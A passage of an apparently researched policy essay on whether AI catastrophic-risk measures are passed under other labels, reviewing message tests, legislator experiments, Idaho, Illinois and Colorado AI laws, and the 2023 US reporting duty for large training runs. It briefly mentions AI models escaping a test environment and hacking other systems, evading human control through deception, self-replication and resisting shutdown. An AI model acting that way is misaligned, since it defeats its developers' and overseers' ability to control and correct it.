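The equations for the public and the newspaper have the same form. The public "leads" Congress in a statistical sense if past data on the public improve the prediction for Congress beyond what Congress's own past data provide.

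The equations can then trace the effect of a sudden burst of activity. In a simplified, invented case with one week of memory and no newspaper, half of any extra public posting carries over to the following week. Congress's extra posts each week equal 30% of its own extra posts from the previous week, plus 0.2 posts for every 1,000 extra posts the public wrote in that previous week. If the public writes 10,000 extra posts, Congress writes 2 extra posts one week later. The week after that, it writes 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from its own earlier posts and 1 from the public's remaining 5,000. In the third week it writes about 1, which brings the total to about 4.6 extra congressional posts.

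Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but found no clear sign of this for ethics or competition. The public's posts accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress posted about AI. The people posting under #AI do not seem to have drawn legislators to ethics, which grew from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to roughly half by the end of 2019 but stayed below a tenth of the public's.

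There is only thin evidence that legislators listen when AI is presented as an economic matter. Schiff's estimate for ethics was smaller than the one for innovation, but it was also less precise, and he did not show that the two differ. Only 187 congressional posts in three years mentioned competition, which is little to analyse. People who use the hashtag are unlikely to represent the public, and something Schiff did not measure, such as a product launch, could prompt ordinary users to post first and legislators a week later. Schiff himself warns against a causal reading. He also had no separate frame for AI safety, which he says became popular only later. Most importantly, posting takes a legislator almost no effort, so even a real influence on posts may not extend to votes.

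### Recent studies of bills, hearings and speeches

More recent research uses documents closer to lawmaking. *AI Watermarking* (2026) starts with one policy instrument, a mark that identifies content as AI-generated, and collects 43 documents that propose it: 32 from 18 American states, ten federal bills and the European Union's AI Act. Six of the state bills became law, two of them in California, but none of the federal bills did.

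Most of the failed bills expired automatically because they were still pending when the legislative session ended. This makes it misleading to compare the wording of successful and unsuccessful bills to find out which labels help bills pass. The legislature did not reject the framing of the expired bills, and may never have considered it.

Starting from a policy instrument is still a good way to study relabelling. A researcher could list the purposes that sponsors in different states gave for the same instrument, such as honest elections or protection from fraud, and check whether the duties it imposed changed with the purpose. If the duties stayed the same, the label would matter less than the third prediction suggests.

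Hearings provide a fuller record of argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies industry influence through six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. It analyzes whole statements, usually about three lines long, to identify themes. This also avoids mistakes that can arise from counting keywords, such as recording support for a comparison with nuclear weapons when a witness says AI is nothing like them. The hearings covered subjects as different as general rules for AI, the future of journalism and faked election material. The same subcommittee thus dealt with AI under several labels, which a researcher cannot work out from the committee's name.

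Testing these theories requires dated lists of ideas, which state task forces provide. *Regulating AI* (2026) draws on reports by official bodies in 11 states. Vermont set up its task force in 2018, and the other ten states followed in 2023 or 2024. A provision that appears in one of these reports and then in a later law would support the second prediction, that solutions exist before the problem becomes prominent. But for most of these states the test comes late, because ChatGPT had already made AI prominent when the task forces started work.

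*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments, has the most useful design for studying the choice of policy instruments. It records whether a speaker describes AI as a threat or an opportunity separately from the response the speaker wants: regulation or restriction, support and investment, training, or compensation. A language model sorts the speeches without being told the speaker's party, whether that party is in government, or what the researchers expect to find. It must base each decision on an explicit claim in the speech.

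Coding the problem separately from the remedy matters because two legislators can agree that AI threatens jobs and still disagree about what to do. One may want to restrict its use, while the other wants to retrain workers. If a study put "regulate AI to save jobs" into a single category, the problem and the remedy would always appear together. Separate categories let researchers test whether speakers with the same diagnosis choose the same remedy regardless of party. If they do, that is strong evidence that the frame influences the remedy. If they divide by party, the frame may matter less than who uses it. Nobody has yet applied this design to catastrophic risk, and a remedy that a speaker names may not become law.

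### What a count of words leaves out

Counting words can show when a frame appeared, who used it and how its share changed. It can also show whether one group's language turned up in another's documents. *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates* does this by comparing lobby groups' position papers with official texts in two European Union debates, one on the environment and one on transport. If the documents are accurately dated, such a comparison can rule out some explanations, since officials cannot have copied a frame before anyone else used it.

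Counting frames is much less useful for explaining why a government chose one policy instrument over another. Geopolitics was the leading frame in only four of Schiff's 63 documents, and competition was the rarest of the three frames in congressional posts, although its share was growing. Yet in October 2022, less than two years after the last of those documents, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The department already had an export licensing system, which may have mattered more than the frame's popularity and which a count of how often officials mentioned China would not have revealed.

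Relabelled measures are hard to identify from their text. Their promoters leave out the reason that some supporters care about most, so a law passed with catastrophic risk in mind may never mention catastrophe and may read the same as one passed purely for security. Lobbying reports can identify an organisation that lobbied on a bill, but they do not reveal its private reasons.

Better evidence would come from successive drafts of the same bill, and from interviews with the drafters and their letters. Suppose the first draft requires a test for loss of control, the second adds a preamble about foreign spies, and the third drops the test. The order would suggest that the bill was reframed before its coverage narrowed, and the drafters might remember who asked for each change. Someone who read only the final text would see the references to national security but have no reason to suspect that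 a test had been removed.

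## Evidence from message tests and experiments on legislators

Sponsors choose the labels of real bills, so bills with different labels usually also differ in their authors, opponents and contents. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. Several have done so with the public or with legislators, but they have mostly measured interest and concern and have seldom asked which policy people want.

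### What people say would move them to act

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, asked 1,063 Americans in an online survey which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, including human extinction.

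The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" choices from its "most" choices and divide by the number of appearances. A message with 1,200 "most" choices and 500 "least" choices would score 0.2.

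The jobs theme did best, children also did well, and existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues base their argument on this ranking. They show the scores in charts but do not state the gaps between themes in the text.

A message can rank low and still persuade people. Respondents choose one "most" and one "least" compelling message in every question, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four still has to choose one as the least compelling.

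The results also varied more than the abstract suggests. The abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 that theme ranked fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The survey is therefore better evidence against leading with extinction than against mentioning catastrophe at all. Wording also mattered. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero.

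People may also find a message compelling and do nothing. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Social Change Lab, a British research group, set out to measure action more directly. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to record whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign after reading about different harms. Advocates have since said that in its trial of about 3,500 British adults, extinction again came last, but job loss was also a weak motive for action. If they are right, the two tests agree about extinction but not about jobs.

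### From public concern to a particular law

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worry about everyday harms creates "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Their main example is the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. A government that responded with compulsory tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers or protection for whistleblowers could later apply the same rules to more dangerous failures. They compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

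The survey did not test this step, because respondents chose among messages, not remedies. A parent alarmed by a suicide might equally want a safety test or an age check. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, and that opponents could dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

Concern about jobs could lead even further from safety testing. Scholars of automation have commonly argued that people who feel at risk of losing their jobs want more social insurance, such as unemployment benefits, though the link may be looser than that. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. These participants felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026)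 surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and substantial demand for government action. They also recorded signatures on real petitions, which are better evidence of commitment than stated preferences. None of this suggests that worried workers would ask for safety testing, such as checks on whether a model resists being switched off.

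Polls show that support for a measure depends on how pollsters describe it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI safety measures, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, partly to test whether changes in wording altered their preferences (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Support for oversight ranged from 78% down to 59%, the figure for national-security testing of the most capable models (*The AI Safety Majority*). This suggests that security is not the most popular label, but "national-security testing" describes a particular kind of test as well as a reason for it, so the label may not explain the lower figure.

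People can also agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% favoured pausing its development. Some of those who saw the risk but did not favour a pause may have preferred a different measure, and some may have thought the risk worth taking.

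### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other harms

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. According to their summary, reproduced by Neuroscience News, the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

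This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose a subject. Jones and Baumgartner distinguish between the many subjects that specialists can handle and the few that a whole legislature can, which suggests that crowding out is more likely there.

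People who promote relabelled measures also need to know about the opposite effect. A voter persuaded to care about chatbots and children might later worry more about losing control of AI, or might feel that the new child-protection law has dealt with the problem. Hoes and Gilardi's main results do not show which happens.

### What gets a legislator's attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report a field experiment they ran with a think tank that specialises in AI. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They measured engagement by counting webinar registrations, webinar attendance and clicks on links to further resources.

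Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged in the control group, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with stories. The competition and ethics frames did equally well, which suggests that a sponsor doesn't need to present AI as an economic race to get legislators to look at a proposal.

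Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive, so the same emails might be less effective now that AI bills are common. The experiment also did not include a message about extinction or loss of control, and ethics is a much broader and more familiar subject than catastrophe.

The larger difficulty is that clicks don't reliably measure support, since an aide may open a link to prepare a case against the proposal. Attention can even accompany a loss of support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Advocates who chose their message by counting clicks would not detect this effect.

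In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment that measured legislators' positions on actual bills. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random to see how the information changed their positions. For each bill, he could then compare the views of legislators who had heard the briefing with the views of those who had not.

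### What advocates should lead with

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms that people already recognise. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025 amid news of a teenager's suicide. They admit that searches are a rough measure of interest. The increase also does not show what sort of regulation people had in mind.

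Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related argument for broadening the movement's base. It describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, a city with a long history of civil disobedience.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, prefers candour. Its article *Feel powerless about AI risk?* tells people who fear a catastrophe to explain their concerns to friends, family and colleagues. It argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't attach enough importance to the issue, and it expects opinion to change quickly because people take cues from those they trust. It adds that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. That fear can motivate them only if the warning names the disaster, since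 a senator who had heard only about chatbots and children could reasonably say that nobody had mentioned loss of control.

Some evidence suggests that people can engage with the idea of extinction when they have time to consider it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, surveyed 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70%. But they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the result is weak evidence of how a stranger would react to a leaflet.

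Recent polls offer more support for candour than the 2025 message test did. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. Asked to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the country's lead, so the competitiveness label looks less necessary with the public. However, the poll followed a summer of alarming news about AI, and people who agree with a pollster may not change their votes.

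Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the approaches. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. After sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August, Engagious proposed a message that starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to OpenAI's model escaping its test environment and hacking others, and ends with catastrophe. The middle step is attractive because it gives people a real example of AI acting against its developers' wishes. But campaigners have much less control over the order of a national debate than over the order of a speech. Berry and colleagues found that reframing is rare in Washington once a debate is under way, so a campaign that begins with harm to children may never reach catastrophe.

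### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared messages about catastrophic risk with messages about its likely substitutes and measured support for specific instruments. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, does part of this. It assigns participants to different videos and measures support for AI regulation separately from support for redistribution and for taxing capital. But its single index of support for AI regulation would not distinguish people who want a safety test from people who want an age check.

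A more direct experiment could work like this:

1. Assign people at random to read about catastrophe, a foreign threat, harm to children or the electricity that data centres use. A fifth group reads something unrelated.
2. Show everyone the same list of measures in random order: a safety test before release, an export licence, an age check, a duty to publish test results, and a limit on data centres' use of power. Each person chooses one.
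3. Invite everyone to sign a real petition for the measure they chose.
4. Repeat the choice a month later, to see whether the effect lasts.

The number to compare is the share of each group that signs for the safety test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people read each of two messages:

| Message | People who sign any petition | Share of signers who choose the safety test | Signatures for the safety test |
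|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Extinction | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The message about children attracts three times as many signers as the message about extinction, but half as many who choose the test. It would win more support for the test than the extinction message only if more than 20% of its signers chose the test. Trippenbach and colleagues' survey bears on the total number of signers, but their policy argument depends on how many choose the test.

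The experiment would be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 680 people per message, or 3,400 in all. That is roughly half the number of offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed.

A second version should involve legislators, since the public does not write amendments. Researchers could brief them, as Zelizer did, on the same testing bill but vary the reason given for it. They would record who agreed to sponsor the bill and which provisions each legislator wanted to remove. If legislators who were told the bill would protect children wanted to drop the test for loss of control more often than those who were told it would prevent catastrophe, the difference in reasons would be the likely cause.

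But legislators talk to one another, so some might hear both reasons. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in a chamber the same reason, but the United States has only 99 state legislative chambers, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

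## Evidence from AI laws in three American states

Legislative records show what happened to a real bill when its sponsors changed their argument, while message experiments can measure only which argument wins support. Jacobson and colleagues studied the records of five AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed state legislators about AI. They wanted to explain why the parties often agreed about AI in those years and why that agreement might not last. Because their study was about polarisation, any conclusion about the choice of remedy is an inference from their cases.

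### Subsystem shopping and partisan triggers

Subsystem shopping, unlike venue shopping, can take place within a single institution. In Idaho, for example, supporters defended the same bill to one House committee, first as a response to racial bias in criminal justice and then as a question of how government uses technology. Sponsors can also combine two policy fields, or try to establish AI as its own.

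Jacobson and colleagues look for four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can make legislators fall back on their party's usual position:

- The definition of the problem. A new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, may have no party position attached to it. Racial discrimination does.
- The policy instrument. Telling people that a company uses AI is less divisive than having a regulator supervise the company.
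- The people who take part. A hearing with industry on one side and civil rights groups on the other looks familiar to both parties.
- The policy subsystem. A bill placed in criminal justice or consumer protection may acquire the divisions of that field.

The triggers are hard to separate in practice. A sponsor who presents a bill as civil rights policy also defines the problem that way, and civil rights groups will probably testify.

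### What legislators told the survey

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied, about 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

Legislators of both parties wanted to act early. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about how to regulate and about particular uses:

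| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Government should oversee AI without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

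The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The partisan gap over formal regulation is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, even if the sample was random and everyone in it answered.

The small sample is a bigger problem for the findings of agreement. When the survey offered a list of possible laws, 45% of legislators supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, the option closest to a safety test. Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on this. But a sample this small has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 26 points or more, so the survey could have missed a substantial disagreement. The 45% is also well below the 73% who called AI's risks a major concern, so many legislators evidently accepted the problem without choosing this remedy.

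### Idaho drops a test for bias

Jacobson and colleagues chose their case studies from 19 AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of the laws promoted AI or set up bodies to study it, and only six regulated it. The researchers left out one of the six, an Alabama law on facial recognition, because they could not get enough records on it.

The Idaho law concerns pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Judges can use these estimates to set bail. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2019, and KTVB, a local television station, covered it in *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

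The original text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) barred state and local government from using a tool until somebody had shown it to be "free of bias". A tool met this standard if it predicted equally well for people in groups that discrimination law protects and for everyone else, and its errors were balanced between the two groups. The bill also opened the tools' records to the public and stopped their makers from citing trade secrets to withhold evidence in criminal cases.

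The bill had unexpected opponents and supporters. Idaho's association of criminal defence lawyers opposed it. The association's representative told the House committee that cash bail was unfair to poor defendants, that the tools could help replace it, and that the bill was a "solution in search of a problem". One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail. Jacobson and colleagues say that its director, Jeff Clayton, was central to drafting and amending the bill. They argue that such "disrupted industries" can persuade Republicans to support regulation because they are established lobbies threatened by a new technology.

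Representative Hartgen disputed that the tools were biased, at least over nationality. Chaney replied that the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Clayton called transparency the heart of the bill and urged the committee, "if you don't do anything, do that". A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. It had nothing to do with crime, and it helped to shift the discussion to government's use of AI.

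The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney then moved the *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the entire text and left out the test for bias. The House passed the new version 66–2, according to the Idaho Legislature's record, and Hartgen voted for it. The two opponents were a Democrat and a Republican, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019). The Senate passed the bill 33–0 after further amendment, and the House approved the final text 60–0.

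The amendments strengthened the transparency provisions. *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) gave defendants the right to review the calculations behind their own scores and extended the limit on trade-secret claims to civil cases. But the law no longer stops a court from using a tool that nobody has tested for bias, or one that has failed such a test.

*The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (Clayton, 2019), which JURIST published ten days after the House vote, still praised the bill for requiring that tools be free of bias before use, though Clayton may have written it before the change. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank, had seemed uninterested in that requirement from the start. Its analysis of the original bill, *House Bill 118* (Haunschild, 2019), rated the bill favourably and described it only as making the algorithms public.

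### Why the test disappeared

Jacobson and colleagues mention doubts that anyone could carry out the test, but they emphasise that transparency was a less divisive problem than racial bias. Chaney (2019) gives those doubts more weight. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, he writes that the biggest resistance came when it emerged that the tools could not be shown to be free of bias, so the bill would have ended their use. He did not want to end it, because he hoped researchers might improve the tools. He told a reporter for MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* that the committee had got "bogged down" in the technical requirements. Yet in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones.

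The technical difficulty was real, because the bill's definition can be read as requiring both equal error rates and equally reliable high-risk labels across groups. No realistic tool can achieve both when the groups miss court at different rates. Suppose that there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would miss court. In both groups, a tool labels as high risk 80% of the people who would miss court and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it labels 50 people as high risk, and 40 of them (80%) would miss court. In the second it labels 32, and 16 of them (50%) would miss court, so the label is much less reliable for that group.

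Chaney gave up the test for bias and began talking about transparency instead within about a week, and the same objection may have led him to do both. The Idaho case therefore does not show that the new label caused the test to be removed. The new argument could still have made it easier to give up the test, since a bill about transparency looks complete without one.

The ACLU of Idaho, by contrast, had asked in its statement on the bill for yearly validation and for proof that the tools did not maintain existing bias. John Arnold, whose organisation Arnold Ventures developed a widely used tool, supported the transparency rule but told Chaney that private companies might leave the market if they could not protect their intellectual property. The bail companies lost less than the ACLU, since fewer tools would presumably have suited them whether or not anyone tested the remaining ones for bias.

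### Illinois asks for data and receives none

Some employers use software to analyse applicants' recorded video interviews. In 2019 Illinois required these employers to tell applicants about the software, explain how it works and obtain their consent. The bill left its House committee without debate. On the floor its sponsor, a Democrat, presented notification as something both parties could support, and a Republican agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill". The text contained no enforcement provision or right to damages and did not define artificial intelligence, according to *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Hunton.

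Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification would do little about racial discrimination and might help employers justify using the software. A 2021 amendment requires employers to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they select, reject and hire if they rely solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person. The state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity then checks the data for signs of bias.

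Jacobson and colleagues treat the vote on this amendment as an emerging partisan split, though the split was small. The House passed the amendment 112–5 and the Senate 43–11 (LegiScan, *IL HB0053*, 2021), and the opponents were a minority of Republicans. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", while some of his colleagues thought even reporting was too great a burden on small businesses.

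The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) told legislators that no employer had reported any data in the first cycle. Its director, Richards (2024), reported the same for the second year, as did its *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the third. Employers may have stopped relying on such software alone, or may have ignored the law. Because the law uses the word "solely", an employer can also argue that the duty does not apply if a manager looks over the software's choices. The Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus had presented the measure as a remedy for discrimination in *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes*, but in those three years it gave the state no information about discrimination.

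### Two laws in Colorado

Colorado's legislature divided along party lines over AI in 2021 and then passed a stricter law with Republican votes in 2022. This is how Jacobson and colleagues describe the two laws:

| | Insurance (2021) | Facial recognition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Discrimination against protected groups | Several social and ethical risks, including racial discrimination |
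| Who must comply | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Main provisions | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | A pause on acquiring the technology, interim rules and a working group |
| Witnesses in favour | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics, among others |
| Witnesses against or seeking major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents | The Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company |
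| Vote | Along party lines | Republicans divided |

Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the facial-recognition bill a year later. Jacobson and colleagues think this was partly because the second bill covered both schools and policing, which kept the debate from becoming a standard argument about crime. They also point to differences between the witnesses. Insurers, who had used AI themselves, were united against regulation, whereas users of facial recognition were divided, and a police chiefs' association supported a pause. Clearview, a facial-recognition company founded in 2017, had little lobbying experience.

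The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. The 2022 law also restricted government agencies instead of private companies, and that alone may have attracted Republicans who distrust business regulation. This seriously limits what people who want tests of AI models can learn from the comparison, because the developers they want to regulate are mostly private companies.

### The price of agreement

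Idaho's original bill was structured much like a bill on testing large AI models before release, since nobody could use a tool until it had passed a test. Legislators agreed to the bill almost unanimously after replacing the requirement to pass with a requirement to disclose. If an AI safety bill were changed in the same way, developers would have to publish their test results but could release a model that had failed. The mildest duties also met the least resistance in Illinois, though legislators there did not remove a stronger duty from the 2019 bill.

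Colorado's facial-recognition law is the exception. Its sponsors won votes from both parties for a pause, a stronger measure than the self-testing that divided legislators in 2021. So a definition of the problem that attracts votes does not always weaken the remedy, and which companies or agencies must comply may matter as much as the definition.

Idaho's legislators discussed racial bias openly before they dropped the test, so its supporters could object and ask for it again later. Sponsors of a relabelled measure who have kept quiet about loss of control could not easily do either.

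Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted notice and consent as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans may have accepted them as a light burden and an implicit approval of AI use. There is some support for both views in Illinois, where a second law followed within two years but has produced no data.

The researchers studied only bills that passed, because these leave fuller records and show how party differences affect a finished law. Failed bills would be especially useful for judging the remedy. If similar bills with a strict test failed in other states, Idaho's sponsors probably got as much as they could, but if some passed, the sponsors may have given up too much. None of the five laws dealt with catastrophic risk, so it is also unclear whether legislators would treat a test for loss of control as they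 treated a test for racial bias.

### Why agreement became harder

Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunities for bipartisan laws have narrowed since 2022. AI has become tied to issues that already divide the parties, developers have learned to lobby across many states, and legislators have moved from notice and consent to stronger measures. The risks also seem more concrete now, so legislators may be less willing to defer to academics. This is a plausible extension of their cases, which end in 2022, but for later years they rely on opinion research and changes in federal policy.

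Some experimental evidence supports the point about instruments. *Solution spillover* reports that liberals and conservatives became divided on issues that had not divided them before, when those issues were paired with a solution that suited one side. People appear to play down a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. Sponsors who choose a neutral label may therefore lose its advantage once they attach a strict duty to it.

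Colorado's later experience suggests that strong duties are also hard to keep. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement for the state's broader 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, which substantially altered employers' obligations, according to the page *Artificial Intelligence* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Yet by July 2026 most states under one party's full control, Republican or Democratic, had enacted AI laws. This count does not separate laws with strict duties from those with mild ones. If the opportunity for agreement has narrowed, it may have narrowed mainly for strict laws.

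## Evidence from catastrophic-risk measures passed under other labels

Unlike the laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, some measures addressed catastrophic risk or had supporters who hoped they would. Five such cases make it possible to compare what people worried about catastrophe wanted with what governments adopted.

Such cases are hard to choose fairly, because sincere security and child-protection measures shouldn't be counted as disguised risk measures. Companies were checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences years before ChatGPT, and a parent can want limits on chatbots without having an opinion on superintelligence. Anyone who counts all such laws as risk measures will find that most do little about catastrophe, but only because their sponsors never meant them to. The five cases are also well known, while a bill that borrowed a label and died in committee would leave little trace.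 They can therefore show that a predicted result doesn't always follow, but not how often it does.

| Measure | Label | Venue | Instrument | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs (2023) | National defence | US Commerce Department | Survey of industry | Any president |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Transparency | State legislature; existing state offices | Published safety plans; incident reports | The legislature; Congress, by overriding it |
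| DNA synthesis screening (2024) | Biosecurity | White House science office; research agencies | Condition on federal grants | Any president |
| EU duties on general-purpose models (2024) | Product safety | EU legislature; European Commission | Model evaluations; power of recall | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Chatbot rules and data-centre pauses (2025 onwards) | Child protection; local services | State legislatures; local councils | Notices and procedures; building pauses | The same bodies; Congress, by overriding them |

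### Training runs as a defence matter

Many people who feared catastrophe wanted governments to learn about the most powerful models before the public could use them. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 partly met this goal. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous (Federal Register, 2023). The definition covered models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself.

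The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word or word fragment in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore pass that threshold if it were trained on about 17 trillion words or fragments.

The order thus mentioned loss of control openly, and its defence label came from the law behind it. Congress had given the president no general power to regulate AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents collect information about industry and influence it in the interest of national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted this Cold War law with the order's concern about matters such as discrimination and lost jobs. The Act also brought an odd venue, because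 the committees responsible for it are House Financial Services and Senate Banking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A legislator who wanted to write the reporting duty into the Act would therefore have had to persuade specialists in banking.

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys defence suppliers. That September, the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would add the duty to its regulations on industrial surveys. It planned to collect the answers under an existing approval for such surveys. Each quarter, companies would email the bureau a notice of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would qualify. Its plan to use its survey regulations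 fits the first prediction, that an institution will choose a policy instrument it already has.

The bureau also gave new reasons for the duty. Officials wrote that defence manufacturers needed advanced models to stay competitive, and that the reports would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of such models. The same survey could therefore have led officials to promote the technology whose dangers it recorded. But the bureau still wanted test results on biological weapons and self-replication, and it justified its interest in safety partly because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use. The third prediction, that coverage will shrink to what the label justifies, was mostly wrong here, because officials found a defence reason for almost everything in the original duty.

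The reports were of limited use against catastrophe because the rule gave the bureau no power to stop a release, and the bureau had to keep the answers confidential. The bureau sent developers one compulsory survey, in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the bureau had finalized its rule.

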